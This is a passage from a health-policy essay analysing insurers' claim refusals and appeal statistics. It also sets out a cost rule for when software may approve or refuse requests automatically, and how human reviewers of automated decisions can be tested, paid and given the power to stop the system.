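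Marketplace claims also arrive after treatment, so the dispute is over who pays. Only 5% of the reasons insurers gave for refusing them concerned medical necessity, while 25% were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information. Nobody has much reason to appeal the refusal of a duplicate claim. The Marketplace's 0.3% appeal rate is therefore weaker evidence that patients are giving up than the 11.5% rate in Medicare Advantage, where a refusal can stop treatment.

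### Who appeals

Many patients don't know they can appeal a refusal to someone outside the insurer. In a 2023 survey, KFF found that 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, while 51% were unsure and 9% thought they had no such right. Awareness was lowest among people with marketplace insurance, at 34%, compared with 58% in Medicare. Only one in ten adults with an insurance problem in the past year had filed a formal appeal.

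Others know about appeals but can't manage one. The Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* describes a helpline where nearly a third of calls are questions about refusals. Some callers don't know how to begin an appeal, and others can't wait that long for care. HHS OIG found that insurers refused 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people already living in nursing homes, compared with 11% from everyone else. If appeals were the only human check, many of the people who most needed it would be too frail to appeal without help.

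Appeals are more common when more money is at stake. Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a skilled nursing stay in 2023, $24,000 for inpatient rehabilitation and $43,000 for long-term acute care, according to KFF, and appeal rates rise in the same order. This may be because sicker patients have more to lose, or because hospitals and care facilities put more effort into expensive cases. Either way, someone refused a $112 walker probably has less help with an appeal than someone refused a $43,000 hospital stay.

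### Waiting for the appeal

Delay can harm even patients who win their appeals. KFF reports that an initial refusal delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average, and the Medicare Rights Center says that 17% of those who appealed a skilled nursing refusal waited ten days or more. Patients usually wait in hospital, where extra days raise the risk of infections and falls, according to HealthDay. Many also owe a daily charge for the hospital bed. In HHS OIG's 2019 sample, a patient with endometrial cancer waited five weeks from the first request for approval of a CT scan that doctors needed to see how far the cancer had spread and choose the treatment.

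Appeals also discourage careless refusals less than mandatory review does, because review adds a cost to every refusal. At the 2024 appeal rate, an insurer that lost every appeal would still avoid paying for about 88 of every 100 requests it refused, unless doctors resubmitted them.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The 80.7% covers only refusals that patients appealed, though critics of insurers often treat it as the share of all refusals that were wrong. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, patients appeal 100 of the refusals, and 80 of those appeals succeed. If every ruling is correct, 80 of the appealed refusals were wrong and 20 were justified, but nobody has checked the other 900, so the overall share of wrongful refusals is unknown.

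- If all 900 were justified, the share of wrongful refusals is 80 ÷ 1,000 = 8%.
- If all 900 were wrongful, it is (80 + 900) ÷ 1,000 = 98%.

The same method gives a range of 9% to 98% for Medicare Advantage in 2024, and 0.1% to 99.8% for marketplace claims. Long-term acute care has a narrower range, 13% to 77%, because more people appealed. Overturn rates can also be misleading. In long-term acute care, insurers overturned only 36% of appealed refusals, but that was 13% of all refusals, compared with 9% for Medicare Advantage as a whole.

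The share of all refusals that were wrong is probably well below 80%, because people with good cases are more likely to appeal. But many patients never learned that they could object, so we can't assume that most unappealed refusals were justified.

Even the lower end of the range depends on the appeal rulings being correct. In Medicare Advantage, the insurer hears the first appeal, and if it upholds the refusal, the case goes to an independent reviewer. KFF says an insurer may prefer to reverse its refusal, because losing at that next stage hurts its public star rating. Some overturned refusals may therefore have been justified. Insurers also say that many refusals result from missing documents, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. If the doctor sends the missing documents with the appeal, the insurer can be right both to refuse at first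 and to approve later. Appeals can also leave a wrong refusal in place, as when a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal of a vitamin D test that an outside reviewer later approved.

Becker's reports that UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of the skilled nursing refusals that were appealed. Missing documents could explain many of these reversals, but when an insurer reverses almost every refusal that is appealed, whether a patient gets care depends mainly on whether somebody appeals. An appeal that nearly always succeeds also gives little assurance that anyone considered the case carefully.

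### The 90% claim about nH Predict

The patients suing UnitedHealth allege that nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need post-acute care, has a 90% error rate. They base this on appeals, so the figure has the same weakness. It also runs together three different measures. Suppose the model makes 10,000 predictions, the insurer ends payment in 1,000 of those cases, 100 patients appeal and 90 win. If the rulings are correct:

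- 90% of the appeals succeeded.
- Between 9% and 99% of the refusals were wrongful.
- The 90 successful appeals make up 0.9% of the model's predictions.

The patients' allegation that most refusals were wrongful could be true, but appeals can't prove it. The nearest official figure seems to support them. HHS OIG found that insurers overturned 97% of appealed skilled nursing refusals issued by naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that supplies the model. But those refusals concerned admission to a nursing facility, whereas the lawsuit is mainly about payment that ended too early. They were also decisions by naviHealth as a company, not by the model alone.

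A proper test would use a random sample of stays for which the company stopped paying, whether or not the patient appealed. Independent clinicians would then judge from the full records, without seeing the prediction, whether each patient still qualified for care.

### Checking a random sample

HHS OIG's study of 2019 refusals used this kind of random re-review, and it remains the best evidence on how often Medicare Advantage insurers wrongly refuse prior authorization. It estimated that 13.3% of refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. With only 247 eligible files, the 95% confidence interval ran from 8.9% to 19.3%. A sample of about 1,000 files would roughly halve that range and would still be a tiny fraction of the 4.1 million refusals a year.

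In the same year, insurers overturned more than 80% of the refusals that patients appealed, about six times the error rate that HHS OIG estimated. The two sets of figures also offer some support for the insurers' point about missing documents. Patients appealed 7.5% of refusals in 2019, so at least 6% of all refusals were overturned. HHS OIG estimated that only 2.8% of refusals were both wrongful and reversed within three months. If both figures are right, more than half of the overturned refusals were justified on the original file. This comparison is rough, because HHS OIG studied a single week at 15 insurers and the 2.8% could be as high as 5.7%.

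The 13.3% may be too low because of how the reviewers worked. A single physician could decide that a service was unnecessary, but a panel of three had to agree before it counted as necessary. The reviewers also saw only the records that insurers sent them.

Other considerations suggest the rate may be lower today. Some of these refusals rested on insurers' own clinical criteria, and CMS told the investigators that it might allow such criteria if they didn't contradict Medicare's rules. A later regulation, in effect since 2024, made the limits clearer. According to MedCity News (2026), the industry group Better Medicare Alliance also objects that even HHS OIG's 2024 data predate insurers' recent cuts in prior authorization. Those cuts prevent refusals for the affected services, but they don't show how many of the remaining refusals are wrong.

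HHS OIG's 2026 reports on post-acute care used insurers' records of refusals and appeals and did not re-examine patients' files. CMS checks a sample of refusals in its annual audits, but as of 2022 it did not use the audits to calculate an error rate. It could probably do so by drawing the samples at random and publishing the results.

### Appeals written by AI

Software may soon make appeals much more common. Mello and colleagues describe tools that gather the relevant parts of a patient's record, draft the letter and predict which refusals an insurer is most likely to overturn. These tools could help patients whose doctors have no time to write appeals, and could make careless refusals more expensive for insurers. But Mello and colleagues say there is still little concrete evidence of how well AI tools work in insurance, and a drafted letter can contain hallucinations. If the letter includes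 a symptom that isn't in the record, the patient may lose an appeal he should have won.

Making appeals easier would also weaken the argument about clinicians' time. If people appealed half of all refusals instead of 11.5%, the million hours would allow only 30 minutes per appeal, down from more than two hours.

These tools would also change what the overturn rate measures. Suppose 130 of an insurer's 1,000 refusals are wrongful. If doctors use a tool to appeal only the 100 strongest cases and 95 succeed, the overturn rate is 95%. If the tool makes appealing so easy that patients contest all 1,000 refusals, and every ruling is correct, the rate falls to 13%, even though the insurer has made the same number of errors.

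Tools that predict whether an appeal will succeed may repeat past errors. Suppose an insurer has always upheld its refusals of back scans for patients with less than six weeks of physiotherapy. The software may rate the MRI patient's appeal as hopeless, although his weak foot means he qualifies. If his doctor then doesn't appeal, the insurer never has to reconsider. Mello and colleagues warn that this gives insurers a perverse incentive to keep refusing, because each upheld refusal makes the next appeal look less worthwhile.

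Insurers could also use software to answer the large number of appeals. If one program refuses a scan, another writes the appeal and a third rejects it, the patient has had an appeal but no person has considered the case. A rule that lets software refuse first would therefore have to require that a person decide each appeal, with the full record and the power to reverse the refusal.

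## Matching the form of control to the decision

Whether a payer should let software refuse a request before a clinician reviews it depends on how often the software would be wrong, how much harm its mistakes would do and how much the clinician's review costs. A payer can combine these factors in a simple calculation, and the answer will vary by request.

### A cost rule

Let p be the software's estimate of the probability that a request meets the coverage rules. Assume that the estimate is calibrated, so that among 1,000 requests with p = 0.9, about 900 really do meet the rules. Let r be the cost of a clinician's review, A the cost of a wrongful approval and D the harm of a wrongful refusal, all in dollars. If the clinician never makes a mistake, the payer's expected cost is

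- (1 − p) × A for an automatic approval
- p × D for an automatic refusal
- r for a review.

The payer should therefore approve automatically if (1 − p)A is below r, and refuse automatically only if pD is below r. Take r = $50, A = $1,000 and D = $20,000 (invented figures, like most of those in this section):

- Approve automatically if (1 − p) × $1,000 < $50, which means p above 0.95.
- Refuse automatically if p × $20,000 < $50, which means p below 0.0025.

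The software may approve a request with a one in 20 chance of failing the rules, but it may refuse one only if the chance that it qualifies is below one in 400. Clinicians review everything in between. The two thresholds differ only because D is 20 times as large as A.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to statistical work published in 1970 on models that pass a case on when they are likely to be wrong. ("Reject" here means declining to predict, not turning a patient down.) The best-known version, Chow's rule, treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, so its two thresholds are symmetrical. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which passing a case on counts as a fifth as bad as a mistake, and the model answers only when one answer is more than 80% likely. The paper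 also notes that the exact probability doesn't matter, only which side of the threshold it falls on, so a payer that approves requests above 95% doesn't need to know whether one is at 96% or 99%.

The same arithmetic shows when prior authorization is worthwhile. If each review costs $50 and saves $1,000 when a request fails the rules, reviewing every request for a service breaks even when 5% fail. Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of requests from 2019 to 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy, so the average service is near break-even. According to *Evaluation of Prior Authorization in Medicare Nonemergent Ambulance Transport*, traditional Medicare has mostly limited prior authorization to services with documented high levels of improper payment. If 30% of requests for such a service fail the rules, a $50 review saves $300 on average. These calculations leave out requests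 that doctors never make because they expect a refusal. The ambulance paper cites earlier studies that linked prior authorization to lower spending on the targeted service, though in some of them the link weakened over time.

### When reviewers make mistakes

Real clinicians wrongly refuse some requests that qualify. If m is the share they get wrong in this way, a review costs r + p × m × D, and the payer should approve automatically when p is above (A − r) ÷ (A + mD). The thresholds then move a long way:

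| Qualifying requests that reviewers wrongly refuse | Approve automatically if p is above | Refuse automatically if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 0.25% |
| 5% | 48% | 0.26% |
| 10% | 32% | 0.28% |
| 50% | 9% | 0.50% |

When reviewers are less accurate, the payer should automatically approve many more requests but automatically refuse hardly any more. A careless reviewer wrongly refuses some requests that the payer could simply have approved, and each wrongful refusal does 20 times as much harm as a wrongful approval. With no reviewers, the payer should approve any request with more than about a 5% chance of qualifying.

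According to figures for 2018 and 2019, Medicare Advantage insurers wrongly refused less than 1% of the requests that qualified, but mistakes are probably far more common among the doubtful requests that software would leave for clinicians.

No payer should follow the table exactly, because doctors would send more weak requests if they learned that any request with a one in three chance of qualifying was approved. The fall in procedures during Medicare's trial suggests that doctors respond strongly to such checks. The table better supports improving reviewers, or dropping checks on cheap services, than approving nearly everything. Delay also strengthens the case for fewer checks. If waiting for a review does $100 of harm to a patient who qualifies, the first threshold falls from 95% to 86% even with perfect reviewers.

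### When the probability is wrong

The rule also fails if the software's probabilities are wrong, and a model whose probabilities are right in one place can be wrong in another. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) gives an invented example from breast imaging. A model reports a 70% chance that a finding belongs in the "probably benign" category. If a clinic uses the same model on patients with more suspicious findings, the correct figure for an identical image is 28%.

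Insurers could easily make this mistake. A payer might take a model trained on requests of which 95% met the rules and use it on services that the payer checks because doctors overuse them, where only 80% of requests meet the rules. If the files otherwise look alike, a request that the model scores at 96% has about an 83% chance of qualifying. If reviewers made no errors, that request should have gone to a reviewer.

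Humpherys and Jones also stress that calibration describes groups, not individual patients. Software that gave every request a score of 95% would be perfectly calibrated but useless if 95% of requests qualified. Other calibrated scores could be more dangerous. If 20 of 10,000 requests with a score of 0.2% qualify, the scores are accurate on average and low enough for automatic refusal. But if all 20 come from the 400 patients whose notes arrived as scans, those patients have a 5% chance of qualifying, which is 20 times the limit.

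One remedy is to send unfamiliar files to a person whatever their score. Hendrickx and colleagues call this novelty rejection. A separate filter can do it before the case reaches the main model. A payer could apply it to handwritten notes, rare diseases and services whose coverage rules have just changed.

A payer can also test the threshold on cases that the developers did not use. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) describes a procedure that uses 250 decisions to propose possible thresholds and another 996, one per patient, to check that the error rate stays below a chosen limit. This is fairly easy for approvals. If independent clinicians recheck 59 automatic approvals at random and find no mistakes, the payer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% are wrong. To show that fewer than 0.25% of automatic refusals are wrong, the clinicians would have to recheck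 about 1,200 and find no mistakes, or about 1,900 if they found one, so a sample of 996 would be too small even if every refusal were correct. Few payers will have this evidence for any medical refusal, and they would have to collect it again whenever the software changed.

### Who sets D

An insurer pays r and A itself, but the patient bears most of D. If the insurer counted only the $100 it spends on handling a complaint as D, then under the same rule it would automatically refuse every request with less than a 50% chance of qualifying. A regulator or public payer should therefore set D, publish it and apply it to both insurers and their vendors.

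There is little evidence on how large D should be. *Patient Perspectives on Prior Authorization for Cancer Care* cites a survey of 730 oncologists in which nearly a third said prior authorization had led to an adverse event, such as a hospital stay or permanent disability, and 7% said it had contributed to a patient's death. These figures are doctors' own judgments, include harm from delay, and don't give a rate of harm per refusal. But they show that cancer treatment and a walking frame should not have the same D. With D at $500, the limit for automatic refusal is 10%. With D at $500,000, it is 0.01%, which no realistic test could confirm. A few classes, based on type of service and urgency and each with its own D, would probably be enough.

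The value also has to reflect the individual patient's risk, which a diagnosis label can hide. Humpherys and Jones describe an invented patient with chest pain whose most likely diagnosis is acid reflux, at 52%, but who also has a 30% chance of a serious cause, such as a blood clot in the lung. People with reflux have a 0.1% risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days. Averaging that risk across all the possible diagnoses, weighted by their probability, gives 5.6% for this patient. An insurer whose software recorded only "reflux" might treat refusing a scan as almost harmless.

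If reviewing a refusal costs $50 and 13% of refusals are wrong, review costs about $385 per wrongful refusal. A payer that won't spend this is implicitly valuing the harm of a wrongful refusal at less than $385. Many people will dislike putting a price on such harm, but publishing the figure lets them object to it.

### Four conditions for a reviewing doctor

The cost rule only determines which files a person should read. Whether her reading helps depends on other conditions. Drawing on philosophical work on moral responsibility, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person can reliably prevent harm only if some action of hers would avert it (causal power), she knows enough to choose that action (epistemic access), she can decide on it and carry it through (self-control), and she wants to prevent the harm (fitting intentions).

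The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, adopted these conditions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It describes the third as the freedom to override, whereas Sterz and colleagues also include alertness and a clear head. The EDPS then published practical questions in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions that a health insurer could also use. The tests below apply the four conditions to an insurer's doctor.

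| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Causal power | Trace her last 50 reversals. Did the insurer pay every time, without a manager's consent? |
| Knowledge | Give her 20 closed files on her usual screen, some with a decisive fact deep in the notes. Does she find it? |
| Self-control | Compare the share of errors she catches early and late in a shift, and on light and heavy days. |
| Fitting intentions | Read her contract, targets and appraisals. Would she lose anything by reversing twice as many refusals? |

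All four must hold. A doctor with the full file and half an hour to read it is still a poor safeguard if her bonus depends on refusals.

The first test traces what happened because a power that exists on paper may not work in practice. Sterz and colleagues call such powers "pseudo-options" and give the example of a stop button that doesn't work. Polish job centre clerks had the legal power to change the profiles that software assigned, but EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that lacking a meaningful choice also weakens people's sense of responsibility. People who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less connected to its crash, than people who had a meaningful choice. A doctor whose reversals of an algorithm's decisions never take effect may also stop looking for errors,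 though the experiment didn't measure this.

Self-control depends partly on workload. Sterz and colleagues point out that a dull enough job makes anyone's mind wander, and that long periods without a failure can make people careless. The EDPS checklist suggests a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during reviews, and rotation between kinds of work.

Fitting intentions are the hardest condition to secure. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must both prevent unfair hiring and invite only the best candidates. An insurer's medical director, who must protect patients and control spending, faces a similar conflict. EDPS notes that employees in the European study of hiring and lending staff tended to put their company's interests before fairness. Better job design can encourage good intentions, but *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers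 may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

The law is also weakest on intentions. Sterz and colleagues found that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act reflects causal power, knowledge and self-control, but has little direct equivalent for fitting intentions. A payer could probably comply with it while rewarding reviewers for refusals. However, a payer cannot avoid the article merely by adding a reviewer. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) state that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system counts as high-risk, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). The draft is not binding and leaves advice on how to meet the duties to later guidelines.

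Sterz and colleagues add that a doctor who must justify only her overrides may let a doubtful refusal stand. Requiring the same short explanation when she agrees with the software would remove the difference in effort.

### What better review is worth

If 13% of proposed refusals are wrong and each wrongful refusal does $20,000 of harm, every percentage point added to the catch rate is worth 0.01 × 0.13 × $20,000 = $26 per file. If the harm is $500, it is worth 65 cents. The table compares these values with the extra cost of several designs, assuming a clinician's time costs $200 an hour. It does not account for correct refusals that reviewers reverse by mistake.

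| Design | Extra cost per refusal | Gain in catch rate needed if D = $20,000 | Gain needed if D = $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the full file before seeing a summary or advice (8 more minutes) | $27 | 1 point | 41 points |
| Spend 15 minutes instead of 5 | $33 | 1.3 points | 51 points |
| Add a second, independent reviewer | $50 | 1.9 points | 77 points |
| Plant one error for every 50 files | $1 | 0.04 points | 1.5 points |
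| Recheck 1,000 of 100,000 refusals, at $100 each | $1 | 0.04 points | 1.5 points |

Expensive forms of human control need to achieve only a little to recover their cost when a refusal is serious. They are very unlikely to recover it for minor refusals, where the payer would do better to approve the request or drop the check.

### What the reviewer sees, and when

Having doctors decide before they see the machine's advice is a small burden relative to the harm it might prevent, but nobody has shown how much it prevents. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, all the dermatology physicians answered first, so there was no comparison group. They still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the tool was wrong. They also still took good advice, switching to the tool's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where they were wrong and it was right. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that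 making people think about a case before they decide partly counters the influence of a machine's suggestion, though people accept such systems less readily. The EDPS suggests the method for tasks that are not urgent, which would include most prior authorization requests but not a hospital discharge due that afternoon.

The attestation that Mello and colleagues propose is stricter. Insurers would attest that they use AI only for straightforward approvals and that clinicians judge complex requests without its summary or recommendation. No experiment has tested this arrangement on insurers' reviewers, and the attestation's value depends on how well the regulator can check it. Removing the recommendation seems more important than removing the summary, since an index of the relevant pages, alongside the full file, would still save much of the time.

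They would also have insurers vet tools before adopting them, with the highest scrutiny for any that could wrongly indicate that a request can't be approved. For complex decisions, this may mean not using AI until it improves. After adoption, insurers should look beyond speed and refusal rates, test for bias, collect staff reports of hallucinations and update models when coverage policies change. Staff need training in the tools' common errors. These steps are sensible but require enough staff to carry them out. Mello and colleagues mention one large insurer with 1,000 AI tools, which they think is too many for meaningful oversight to be realistic. The insurer would have to use fewer tools or concentrate its oversight on those that can lead to a refusal.

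### Checking the reviewers

Airport security already uses planted errors. Software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments, and screeners learn at once whether they missed one. EDPS recommends the technique to keep people alert, but gives no figure for how much it helps. An insurer could use closed or invented files, so that no patient's care depended on the result. If one file in 50 contained a planted error, a doctor who reads 30 files a day would need about 83 working days to see 50 planted errors. If she caught 25 of them, her true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 36% to 64%. Results for a whole team would come much sooner.

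Random rechecks measure the errors that actually occur. The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example sampling rate and calls for a sample with both positive and negative outcomes, which for a payer means approvals and refusals. A fixed percentage makes little sense because precision depends mainly on the number of files checked. Checking 10% of 2,000 refusals gives a small fund too few files, while checking 10% of a million wastes clinicians' time. Sampling finds mistakes only after they have done harm, as EDPS warns, so when a recheck reveals a fault, the payer should find and reopen similar cases.

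A minimum review time would stop doctors from signing off on files in ten seconds, but a doctor can leave a file open without reading it. It also wastes time on easy cases. A limit on files per shift is harder to evade and lets a doctor spend two minutes on one file and 40 on another. The EDPS checklist also calls for more than one person to oversee high-stakes decisions independently. If two doctors each catch half of the errors, and their misses are independent, together they catch 75%. They will catch far fewer if both see the same misleading summary.

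### Pay, publicity and the power to stop

No trial seems to have measured how reviewers' pay affects wrongful refusals. The case for separating pay from refusals rests on what organisations do when they reward volume or savings. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, EDPS writes, targets favoured the number of debt notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed the notices without proper review. Changing the reward need not cost more. At $855 per refusal, as in the earlier example from Medicare's trial, a vendor that decides 1,000 requests and refuses 200 earns $171,000. Medicare could instead pay $171 for every request, whatever the answer. But a flat fee removes a motive to look for waste, and it also rewards haste, so it works only with random rechecks.

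Public reporting is cheap because payers already hold most of the data, but there is little evidence yet that it changes their behaviour. Mello and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors when they have used AI. They want regulators to make insurers disclose which tools they used, how they applied them and what results the tools produced. If insurers had to report only refusal rates, they could lower them by calling requests incomplete. The share of planted errors caught and the results of independent rechecks would be harder to disguise.

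Finally, somebody must be able to stop the software. The EDPS checklist calls for a formal power to halt the entire system over a suspected fault, "without risk of reprisal". The cost of a halt depends on how the payer handles requests while the software is off. If there are 10,000 requests a day, reviewing them all at 15 minutes each would take more than 300 clinicians, and no payer has that many to spare. Approving them all would waste about $500,000 a day if 5% fail the rules. If the payer has no plan to approve at least the low-cost, low-risk requests, patients would wait in a growing queue, and the person with the power to stop the software would hesitate to use it.

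### Six decisions

| Decision | What software may do alone | What people should do |
|---|---|---|
| Approving claims | Approve above a tested threshold | Recheck a random sample; review risky treatments first |
| Refusing claims | Reject on simple facts, such as expired cover | Decide every medical refusal from the full file |
| Flagging fraud | Choose whom to audit | Confirm the facts before anyone loses money |
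| Means testing | Grant subsidies | Check doubtful refusals and hear objections |
| Risk adjustment | Calculate transfers | Approve the formula, test it and audit the data |
| Forecasting spending | Produce the forecast | Compare it with results and decide the budget |

The cost rule has a limit when applied to bills for treatment already given. For a $150 bill, A and D may each be about $150. If a review costs $50, the rule would let software refuse any bill with less than a one-in-three chance of being valid. Many of those refusals would be wrong, and the insurer is contractually required to pay the valid bills. A regulator should therefore cap the share of automatic refusals that may be wrong, however small the sums.

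A fraud flag can lead to an audit or to a clinic losing its income, and taking away income needs much stronger evidence. Audits can also cost more than they recover. In the Zambian example, an audit cost $2,400 and the penalty was $1,900, so the payer would lose $500 on each audit even if every clinic it visited had over-reported. Such audits make sense only if they deter false reports, which is a reason to keep choosing some clinics at random.

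Means testing has the same structure as prior authorization. Suppose a subsidy costs $60 a year, a home visit costs $10, and leaving a poor family without cover does $1,000 of harm. If officials always judge eligibility correctly on visits, the payer should grant the subsidy automatically when the chance of eligibility is above 83% and refuse it automatically only when the chance is below 1%. If they wrongly turn away a fifth of the poor families they visit, the first threshold falls to 19%. When the budget is fixed, money for one family is unavailable to another, so A has to include what the other family loses.

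Risk adjustment sets payments by formula, so there are no individual cases for a doctor to review. If the formula pays a fund $4,000 for each member with diabetes but each costs the fund $5,000, the fund has a reason to avoid them. A public body can find such gaps by comparing payments with costs for each group of patients. It should also control who may use the risk scores. Mathauer and Oranje warn that more precise scores can help insurers exclude costly people or charge them more.

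Spending forecasts need the least case-by-case human review, since no one's claim depends on them. A 5% underestimate in a $10 billion budget still leaves a scheme $500 million short, so officials should test each new model on past years and compare it with a simple projection of the current trend. They should also restrict who sees predictions about named patients. If a claims department uses these predictions to decide whose care to question, it is reviewing claims, and patients need the protections that apply to refusals.
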